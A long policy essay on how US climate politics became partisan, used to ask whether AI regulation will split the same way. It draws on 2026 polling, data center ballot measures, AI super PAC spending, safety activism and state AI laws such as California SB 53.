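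Ideology is a less complete explanation. People who want small government have an obvious reason to dislike climate policy, and in the United States concern about the climate has become tied to economic views about as quickly as to party. That did not happen in most of the other countries where a party gap opened. American conservatives also used to hold much the same views on climate change as liberals. And Republicans now like carbon taxes less than Democrats do, even though a tax interferes less with markets than most regulations do.

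### Heninger's explanation

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied this history partly for its lessons for AI safety, attributes the American partisan split to alliances that particular people made. *Environmentalism's Partisanship* summarises the argument that environmentalism was popular before it became partisan. Ronald Reagan wanted smaller government but praised the Montreal Protocol, which the Senate approved unanimously. In 1992 the Senate approved the UN's climate convention without even recording how each senator voted.

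By then, Heninger argues, climate scientists and environmentalists had allied themselves with Democrats. Al Gore had held hearings in the House of Representatives to oppose Reagan's cuts to climate research. After the drought and heat of 1988, environmental groups took up global warming, which connected their work on forests, energy and air pollution. In 1992 Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate, and the Sierra Club endorsed them. In Heninger's view, the movement neglected Republicans who were still willing to listen.

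Clinton and Gore then gave their opponents two easy targets. In 1993 they proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units. It exempted wind and solar power but not nuclear or hydroelectric power, which emit no carbon dioxide either. Industries lobbied for exemptions, and each exemption encouraged other industries to ask for one. The administration settled for a small increase in the petrol tax, but many House Democrats had already voted for the unpopular energy tax. In 1994 Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years, though gun control and a well-run national campaign also helped them.

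The second target was the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not poor ones. In December Gore flew to Kyoto to rescue the talks, which produced a treaty of that kind. Clinton never submitted it to the Senate.

Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose climate policy. They found allies among conservative think tanks and, increasingly, Republican politicians. Most of the think tanks took no public position on the climate until the mid-1990s, so Heninger thinks environmentalists might have won some of them over.

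Heninger also argues that partisanship did not win the movement more public support or more legislation. Support for environmental spending fell during the 1990s, and belief in global warming was roughly flat from 2001 to 2021. By Heninger's count, Congress passed most of the country's major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s. Later presidents relied on executive action, which their successors reversed. According to a book review from S-USIH, a society for American intellectual history, the United States is the only country to have left the Paris climate agreement and then rejoined it. It joined in 2016, left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021, and President Trump ordered another withdrawal in January 2025.

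The decline in major environmental laws is weaker evidence of partisanship than it looks, because the first big laws on air and water dealt with the worst gaps, and later Congresses passed fewer major laws on many subjects. The parties also continued to agree on some environmental issues. Large majorities of both parties voted to tighten chemical safety rules in 2016, and in 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve a treaty to phase down HFCs, refrigerants that strongly warm the climate. American manufacturers wanted the treaty because they sold the substitutes.

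### Did the movement cause the split?

A published review of Heninger's report recommended rejecting it by academic standards. The reviewer accepted that the partisan split happened and that Clinton and Gore might share the blame, but found little evidence about the environmental movement's own choices. Gore's mistakes count against environmental groups only if those groups could have stopped him.

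The groups' history is also more mixed than the theory implies. The Environmental Defense Fund helped the first President Bush's administration design the market for pollution permits in the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. The Sierra Club had endorsed Reagan's opponent in 1984, but Republican support for environmental spending rose in the following years. Karpf, a political scientist, argues that American environmentalism has been mainly pragmatic throughout its history.

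The reviewer's second objection is that Heninger never works out an alternative. To show that better choices would have kept the issue bipartisan, Heninger would have to name the Republicans the movement could have recruited and say what they would have wanted in return. They might have insisted on a policy too weak to do much. Without Gore, perhaps neither party would have made a serious effort.

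The reviewer also suggests that conflicting interests might have split the parties anyway. In the 1980s nobody was close to passing a law that would cost oil and coal companies much of their business, so the parties could agree more easily. The Montreal Protocol doesn't show that Republicans would have accepted an expensive climate treaty, because DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, could sell replacements for them, while oil companies had no comparable replacement for oil to sell.

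Dunlap and colleagues add that the parties were moving apart on many issues at once, and that Republicans moved further to the right than Democrats did to the left. Heninger reasonably answers that general polarisation doesn't explain why this issue became so extreme, since the choice between protecting the environment and developing energy tied for the largest party gap in a 2023 Gallup poll on 24 issues. The evidence supports the claim that environmentalists missed chances to make the split smaller, but doesn't establish that they could have prevented it.

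### Whether leaders or voters moved first

If politicians lead voters, their positions should change first. A researcher can test this with two equations:

- voters' views(t) = a × voters' views(t−1) + b × leaders' statements(t−1)
- leaders' statements(t) = c × leaders' statements(t−1) + d × voters' views(t−1)

If leaders move voters, b should be large and d close to zero. If voters move leaders, it should be the other way round.

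On global warming, the order of events mostly suggests that voters followed party leaders. The parties in Congress had moved sharply apart on environmental votes by the mid-1990s, but in 1997 their supporters still gave almost the same answers about whether warming had begun. Jon Krosnick and two colleagues surveyed Americans before and after that autumn's debate over Kyoto. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved towards Clinton's position and strong Republicans moved away from it.

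The short interval matters because a gap can also grow when people change parties, and few people could have done so during one autumn. Suppose 60 of 100 Republicans and 70 of 100 Democrats are worried about the climate. If 20 worried Republicans become Democrats and 10 unworried Democrats become Republicans, the share who are worried falls to 44% among Republicans and rises to 82% among Democrats. The gap grows from 10 points to about 37 without anyone changing their mind about the climate.

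Politicians may act before voters do because they expect voters, donors or activists to punish them otherwise. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who supported a carbon tax, lost his party's primary in 2010. Other Republicans may have concluded that staying sceptical was safer.

Republican voters may also have reacted against Democrats. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014 and used software to track what politicians said in the news. Even among Republicans, scepticism tended to follow the parties' messages, especially those from Democrats. After Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, Democrats dominated the coverage, while Republican messages were fewer and more ambiguous until about 2009. An experiment on 3,000 Americans gave further evidence that the messages themselves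 had an effect.

Democrats talk about the climate most when they are trying to pass a law, which is also when industry and conservative groups fight hardest. An apparent reaction to Gore in the polls could therefore be partly a reaction to his opponents' advertising.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested the role of politicians by comparing doubts about climate change with doubts about evolution. Conservatives who followed the news closely were much more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news made no difference to their doubts about evolution. Political messages explain this difference, because politicians argue about the climate far more often than about evolution. A general distrust of science doesn't explain it, since many conservatives reject both findings.

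These effects are probably slow. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) found that real news stories about the parties' positions barely changed most people's policy views. But voters saw such stories about the climate for twenty years, and many had no firm opinion at the start.

### The campaign to create doubt

Organised denial is the main rival explanation. A few physicists with strong anti-socialist views disputed the science, conservative think tanks published their work, and conservative media spread it. Stecuła and colleagues cite the sociologist Robert Brulle's estimate that 91 organisations in this network had a combined annual income of just over $900 million. That figure includes all their income, and many of them also worked on taxes, health care and other subjects, so they spent much less than that on the climate.

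Experimenters have found that even a few misleading statistics can make people less likely to accept that the climate is changing. False claims can also cancel out a message about the scientific consensus, though less reliably when people read the accurate message last. But these experiments measure the effect on people who see the claims, and in Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula argue that there is little evidence the campaign reached most of the public directly.

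The campaign could still have worked through politicians. After the Republicans won Congress in 1994, committees invited about as many sceptics as mainstream scientists to climate hearings, and newspapers quoted both. Dunlap and colleagues think that the campaign made denial normal among Republican politicians and activists. Republican voters seem to have stopped trusting the people who warned them about global warming before they rejected the warning itself. By 2004, the party gap in Gallup's polls had reached 38 points on whether the news exaggerated global warming, but was only 15 points on whether warming had begun.

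The two explanations fit together fairly well. Think tanks supplied Republican politicians with arguments, and the prominence of Gore and other Democrats gave Republican voters a reason to want those arguments. Brulle's own research supports combining the two explanations. In a 2012 study, he and two colleagues found that statements by Democrats in Congress raised public concern and Republican votes against environmental bills lowered it. Street protest can't have been a major cause of the original split, because the gap had reached 34 points by 2008, before the first large climate marches.

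### Why the 2009–10 climate bill failed

In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 to pass a bill that would cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Eight Republicans supported it and 44 Democrats opposed it. The Senate never voted on its own version, and Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010.

In 2013, Theda Skocpol, a political scientist and sociologist at Harvard, published the best-known account of why the climate bill failed. She blamed large environmental groups for relying on insider negotiations. They had joined companies such as General Electric and Duke Energy in the US Climate Action Partnership and negotiated a plan that they expected moderate Republicans to accept. But those Republicans were already moving away from climate legislation. Conservative donors and the Tea Party, a right-wing populist movement that emerged in 2009, threatened to back challengers against anyone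 who cooperated. John McCain had sponsored earlier climate bills, but he faced such a challenge in 2010 and didn't support this one.

Skocpol compared this with the campaign for health care reform, which had organised local groups across the country and did get a law passed. She wanted climate campaigners to build a similar network around a policy that returned the money from permits to households, so that voters would have a benefit to defend.

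Skocpol's account only partly supports Heninger's theory. She agrees that Republican opposition was decisive and that campaigners misjudged it, but she thinks that by 2009 the remedy was a stronger mass movement, not another attempt to court Republicans. Dunlap and colleagues list other explanations, including the recession and President Obama's failure to make the bill a priority. The 44 Democratic votes against the bill are also a problem for Skocpol's comparison, since many came from places that produced or burned a lot of coal. Local organisers would have had to persuade people there that the bill wouldn't cost them their jobs. Returning the money doesn't guarantee success either, as Bauman's defeat in Washington State showed.

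### Why nuclear power and GM food divided the parties less

Public risk movements do not always make their issues partisan. Nuclear power and GM food have not split Americans by party the way climate change has. In 2025 Pew found that 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats favoured more nuclear plants. That 17-point gap is about a third the size of the gap on federal climate action, and support had risen in both parties since 2020. Concern about the climate has given Democrats a reason to reconsider nuclear power. In 2024 the Senate passed the ADVANCE Act, a bill to support nuclear power, by 88 votes to 2.

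GM food hardly divided the parties. In 2016 Pew found that 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought it was worse for people's health than other food. California's close vote on labeling GM food suggests that many of these people felt strongly.

The most likely reason GM food didn't become a partisan issue is that party leaders mostly agreed on it. The FDA adopted its lenient policy under the first President Bush, and Clinton's administration kept it. Farmers and food companies had allies in both parties. A Republican and a Democrat negotiated the law that preempted Vermont's GM label, members of both parties voted for it, and Obama signed it. Voters who followed their party's lead therefore had little reason to split over GM food. Concern about it could also appeal to both sides, since someone on the left might distrust Monsanto and someone on the right might distrust the FDA.

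This qualifies the argument that a clash of interests made the climate split inevitable. The movement against GM food also threatened a rich industry, but that industry didn't depend on one party. A clash is more likely to divide the parties when the industry is closer to one of them, as oil and coal companies became to the Republicans during the 1990s.

American opponents of GM food avoided a partisan split but still had little success, and both parties mostly sided against them. A movement supported by one party may at least get some of what it wants when that party wins elections.

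### Laws that one party passes alone

The Senate split 50–50 along party lines on the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, and Vice President Kamala Harris cast the deciding vote. The law offered about $370 billion for energy and climate programmes, mostly as tax credits for clean power, electric cars and factories. The Democrats who wrote it hoped that investment in Republican districts would protect it from repeal.

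That protection was weak. About twenty House Republicans asked their leaders to keep some of the credits, but almost all of them voted for the July 2025 law that cut the credits. The law ended the credits for buying electric cars that September and gave new wind and solar projects only a short time to qualify. Congress kept much of the support for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries, and it couldn't undo projects that companies had already built.

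A partly repealed law can prevent more emissions than a modest one that lasts. Suppose one party passes a law that prevents 100 million tonnes of emissions a year, and after three years the next government halves its effect. Over 15 years, the law prevents 900 million tonnes, with 300 million in the first three years and 600 million in the remaining 12. A bipartisan law that prevents 40 million tonnes a year prevents 600 million over the same period. The partisan law prevents more if more than a quarter of its effect survives. If the next government repeals the partisan law entirely, that law prevents only 300 million tonnes.

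Initial support from both parties doesn't guarantee that a policy will last. Britain's Climate Change Act passed almost unanimously, but the Conservatives now want to repeal it. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave the climate convention that the Senate had easily approved in 1992. A law passed by one party can survive if enough people notice what they would lose. Republicans failed to repeal Obama's health care law in 2017, partly because millions of people had insurance through it.

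Public support alone does little to protect environmental regulation. In February 2026 the EPA overturned its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, which was the basis for federal limits on them. In a survey that April, 74% of registered voters supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, as did 76% of liberal and moderate Republicans and 45% of conservative Republicans, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*. A Republican politician can disregard that support if few of these supporters would change their vote over the issue.

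Some Republicans have backed policies that would cut emissions, but for reasons other than climate change. In April 2025, Senators Bill Cassidy and Lindsey Graham proposed a fee on imports from countries whose factories pollute more. The Liberal Patriot's *The Slow Death of Green Industrial Policy* calls this a marked change for a party that used to reject any talk of a carbon tax, but attributes it mainly to rivalry with China. Cassidy's announcement of the bill did not mention the climate.

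## Polls, elections and laws on AI through 2026

Many Americans in both parties are worried about AI, and most voters don't think of it as either party's issue. The public has not split by party over AI as it did over climate change. But politicians have begun to divide over data centers, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI. Democrats made data centers a main theme of the November 2026 elections.

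### What voters in each party think

AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties chose "too fast", though the Democratic majority was much larger.

In two other polls from the autumn, Politico asked people to imagine that they worked on AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity (Wilkins, *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, 2026), and CNBC asked whether people would support a data center near their home (Political Wire, *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash*, 2026).

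| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Would stop work on AI after seeing signs of danger | 66% | 55% | 11 |
| Would support a data center nearby | 4% | 24% | 20 |

These gaps are closer to the 17-point partisan gap on new nuclear plants than to the 56-point gap on federal climate action.

In its question about extinction, Politico told people to assume that they had seen warning signs, so someone who thinks a disaster very unlikely could still answer "stop". Quinnipiac asked more directly in September and found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). "Somewhat concerned" can mean only mild worry, and neither pollster asked what people would give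 up to reduce the risk.

Jobs and human control divide the parties least. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make protecting workers a high priority, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. Labow found similar shares of Democrats and Republicans on both. The parties differed on priorities they already argued about before AI. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats on limiting environmental harm, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

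These figures don't show whether the gaps are growing. In 2025 Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That one-point gap and the 22-point gap in the table don't show that the parties split within a year, because the questions were different. People can be equally uneasy about a technology and still disagree about whether it is moving too fast, especially when the president wants it to move faster.

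Donald Trump is the obvious person for Republicans to take cues from, and he has opposed slowing AI down. He wrote in August that communities without data centers would end up "backwards and poor". His most loyal supporters seem to agree with him on national AI policy. In the CNBC poll, nearly 55% of people who identified with his MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. But only 29% of them would support a data center within ten miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one. The theory of party cues would predict this difference, because voters can defer to the president more easily on frontier AI than on what gets built near their homes.

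Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Democrats may have an advantage on data centers. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic lead on the issue among battleground voters. Climate Power, which published the poll, campaigns on climate change, so the poll may overstate that lead. Even if the true lead is half that size, data centers are the part of the AI debate most likely to become partisan.

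### Where Congress agrees

Republicans and Democrats in Congress are further apart on data centers than on any other AI issue. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used votes and public statements to score every member from 1 (most sceptical of AI) to 5 (most in favour). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, while the party averages were close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security.

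The close averages are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because many members have said little about AI safety and a scorer has to put them near the middle. Two parties full of undecided people will have similar averages but can still split once their leaders take sides. On climate change, Congress divided before voters did. On data centers, Republican politicians have so far taken a position that most of their voters don't share, at least when one would be built nearby, so the politicians may move back towards their voters instead.

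The Senate's best-known vote on AI also makes the parties look more united than they are. In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill with only Republican votes, and it contained a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was there. Under the Senate's version, states that enforced such laws risked losing federal broadband money instead. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a softer compromise, abandoned it and then moved to delete the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

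By then the ban had failed, so senators who had wanted it gained nothing by voting to keep it. Those who had opposed it all along had different reasons. Seventeen Republican governors had objected that it took power from the states, and Blackburn wanted to protect children online and musicians in Nashville. Few senators were voting out of concern about catastrophic risk. The Senate vote shows that a coalition of people with unrelated complaints can defeat preemption, but it doesn't show that 99 senators would support any particular safety law. The House vote later became a partisan issue. *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026) reports that Democratic groups ran advertisements in swing districts in 2026 attacking Republicans for that vote.

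An unusual alliance appeared on 15 September 2026, when Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised the event. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, lists the other speakers as including Blackburn, the head of a teachers' union, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, an evangelical leader and the mother of a boy who killed himself after talking to a chatbot.

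Sanders and Bannon agreed about the power of the technology companies but disagreed about what to do. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and all other American technology. These policies would be hard to combine, because a government trying to deny a rival computing power would struggle to negotiate a mutual pause with it. Bannon also holds no office. An event like this can still help stop voters from thinking of AI safety as a left-wing cause, which has some value even if the speakers never agree on a bill.

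### Votes on data centers

Opposition to data centers won almost everywhere it was on the ballot in November 2026. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states. Voters passed 27 that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The industry's one win came in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review of large developments. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), which used a different count, found that the restricting side won 46 out of 47 and took 73% of about 260,000 votes.

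Those 260,000 voters aren't a representative sample of the country, since measures reach the ballot mostly in places where some people are already angry. But national polls also show opposition. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data center in their own community. The opposition also crosses party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the measures. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters didn't want a data center nearby, although they still voted for Republican candidates.

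It is less clear how much any of this affected who won. The polls seem to contradict each other:

- An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.
- An NBC poll in October found that 3% considered data centers the most important issue facing the country.
- Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that 1% said AI had driven their vote.

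The difference comes mostly from the questions. A voter can call several issues a major factor but can name only one as the most important. A voter furious about her electricity bill would probably answer "major factor" to the first question and "cost of living" to the second. Lundry therefore calls it an election about affordability, in which data centers were the visible part of the problem. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) replies that 3% is a lot for an issue that hardly existed in 2024. Both points are fair, and together they suggest that data centers mattered to many voters but were the top concern of few.

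Candidates campaigned as if data centers mattered to voters. Democrats and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against them, by Newsweek's count. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, long held by Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Gina Hinojosa, the winner in Texas, promised to halt construction until the state passes laws on water, electricity and property rights. Texas accounts for 41% of the capacity that American developers plan to add in 2028, so even a temporary halt there would restrict development more than all the local measures combined. Her opponent, Greg Abbott, had also grown more sceptical of data centers as the election approached.

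Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis that Reason cites. The message could have failed, but it could equally be that mainly candidates in difficult races used it, or that it stopped working once Republicans adopted it too.

People can vote against a data center for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and wondered why anyone needed more of them, and other voters worried about water and power. Many would presumably be satisfied if the developer went to another state, but that wouldn't reduce the risk of losing control of an advanced AI system. A politician who wins votes easily by blocking a data center may also feel less need to support a complicated law on AI testing.

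### What the super PACs bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the elections, and each had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit behind it. Smaller groups that Gage (2026) calls AI populists in *The AI factions* spent mainly against candidates they considered too close to the industry.

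Groups that favoured regulation spent more than the industry's groups. Gage, using a tracker run by the news site Transformer, puts the total at $72.3 million as of 6 November, with $44.4 million from safety and populist groups and $27.9 million from the industry side. White's (2026) *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* implies a higher AI total of about $79 million, which is the overall $250 million minus the $170.5 million from cryptocurrency companies' super PACs. Late spending can't explain the difference because White's figure is three days older, so the two trackers probably classify some groups differently. The reports that super PACs had to file by 3 December may change both totals.

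The AI industry has given political groups much more than those groups have spent on candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to non-profits that don't name their donors. Leading the Future alone still had more than $20 million after the election. Some of the rest is hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that the network sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks the disclosure rules.

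The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Because Bores had more outside money behind him than against him, and the winner shared his issue, the result is weak evidence that the industry can defeat politicians who oppose it, though other legislators may well have drawn that lesson.

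In the November elections, most of the industry's money went to candidates who were going to win anyway. The Intercept found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency groups also back safe candidates, both to reward their loyalty and to claim a high success rate. The AI super PACs' advertisements often had nothing to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes ads that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting MAGA and a Republican in Texas for being a "MAGA warrior".

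Among the general election races that Gage names, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats, the two main networks did as follows:

| | Democrats they backed | Republicans they backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

The results in the table match the candidates' party more closely than the network that backed them, although Public First called them a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right about 12 of the 13, compared with 8 for guessing that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose. In one Florida district, the industry's Democrat beat the safety network's Republican.

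Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night and won control of Congress, so nearly any group that mostly attacked Republicans would look effective. Two populist groups announced that all eleven of their targets had lost. Both lists included Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so the groups had targeted ten people, nine of them Republicans. Newsweek reported that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records in favour of AI. That figure means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. If 80% of all House Republicans did, about 12 of any 15 losers would be expected to as well.

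To isolate AI's effect on the vote, researchers would have to compare similar districts where candidates of the same party took different positions on it. Nobody has published that comparison yet. For now, the results are better evidence of what politicians will believe than of how AI affected the vote. Public First tried to build support in both parties but has gained several Democratic allies and few Republican ones. This is awkward for a group that wants AI safety to belong to neither party, though the Democratic wave contributed more to the imbalance than the group's own choices did.

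### Marches, threats and pressure on advocates

Public opinion turned against AI without large protests. In February 2026, at most a few hundred people marched past the offices of AI companies in London. A march in San Francisco in March was of similar size, and its participants asked the heads of the leading companies to commit publicly to pausing if the others did too. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike in 2025 against the development of superintelligent AI. One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London because he thought a company could ignore a one-day demonstration.

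Given these numbers, marches can hardly have been the main reason that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. Electricity bills, fear of unemployment and the companies' own warnings reached far more people. Safety advocates may still have influenced opinion through the press, and they had more influence on the wording of laws. Their movement overlaps less with the movement against data centers than news coverage suggests. Residents' groups with no position on superintelligence won most of the local votes.

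The movement is still small but has already had to deal with violence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a senior member of Stop AI, a group that wants to ban superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced systems, both condemned violence, and PauseAI already forbade its members to do anything illegal. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatening the company's headquarters. The man had been a member of PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack. A few days earlier, someone had fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data center and left a note opposing data centers.

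Few Americans could name two AI safety groups, so the moderate ones are unlikely to gain from a radical flank effect, and an attack by someone linked to one group could easily damage them all. The attack on Altman's home doesn't seem to have done such damage on a large scale, since worry about AI was still widespread in both parties five months later. But a survey about AI doesn't measure trust in the activists, which can fall even when support for their cause doesn't.

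Companies have also put direct pressure on their critics. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small group that had supported California's safety bill, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about the bill. OpenAI answered that it wanted to know whether Musk was funding the groups. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, so the question was legitimate, but it is a less convincing reason to ask for messages about state legislation. Answering a subpoena is a small burden for a billion-dollar company but can take up weeks of a small charity's time.

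Leading the Future's campaign against Bores was the other documented case. It was legal and mostly open, and Bores himself said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The safety side has also spent money to defeat candidates, so large donations alone don't show that a campaign is meant to intimidate advocates rather than being ordinary politics. The subpoenas are more troubling because they made it riskier to speak.

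### What has passed and what is proposed

Most American law on advanced AI comes from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores helped write, is similar and due to take effect in January 2027. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

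Congress has passed narrow laws, such as a 2025 act against publishing sexual images, including AI-made ones, without the subject's consent, but no general safety law for advanced AI. In September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Husted sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need, but it failed before the election. The European Union went further in 2024 with its AI Act, which includes testing and transparency requirements, but the EU has since moved to weaken and delay parts of the law.

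Some of the companies now say they want stricter rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for AI development to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei outlined a law that would:

- require risk assessments and outside testing
- put evaluators inside the companies
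- let the government block risky training
- make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He was charging that a leading company wants rules because they will hurt its competitors more than itself. In Yandle's terms, safety campaigners would be the Baptists and Anthropic the bootlegger, and some of the evidence fits. Anthropic is the largest known donor to the network that campaigns for regulation. A company with thousands of employees can also pay for evaluators and risk reports more easily than a new one can.

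The plan itself fits the charge less well. A wait before using a new model to build its successor would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A company that wanted to keep out newcomers would more naturally ask for an expensive licence that everyone needs, including small firms. California's law already avoids putting that burden on small firms, since its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

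Safety advocates have nearly the opposite complaint about Anthropic. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Advocates found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws wasn't precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

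A bill can favour its sponsor by being too strict for small rivals or too weak for the sponsor itself, and the leaked bill gives more reason to suspect the second. But whether a rule favours its sponsor doesn't settle whether it is a good rule. Amodei's plan should be judged by whether each part reduces the risk without imposing an unreasonable burden, and it still lacks the details needed to judge that, such as who decides that training is risky.

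### A safety law and a data center ban

California's Senate Bill 53 is well targeted. It covers catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model could cause one by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for preventing such catastrophes. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic risk. However, the law sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a company with a poor one can comply.

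The law preserves almost all of the technology's benefits, because no company needs permission to release a model. It can also be updated as evidence changes, since from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to revise the law's definitions. These reviews matter because the law applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less.

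The law's weakest point is proportion, and it is probably too lenient. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the main duties. That might be enough if the chance of a catastrophe is tiny. But if that chance is even 0.1% and the catastrophe would kill millions, the earlier calculation about delay suggests that much more expensive precautions would be worthwhile.

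*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that five Ohio towns, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centers outright. Such bans are a good way to prevent noise and the loss of farmland, which are local problems, but a poor way to control electricity prices. Ohio belongs to a regional grid, so a data center in the next county can raise bills in Piqua while paying no taxes there. The bans also do nothing about dangerous AI, because the same computers can run somewhere else.

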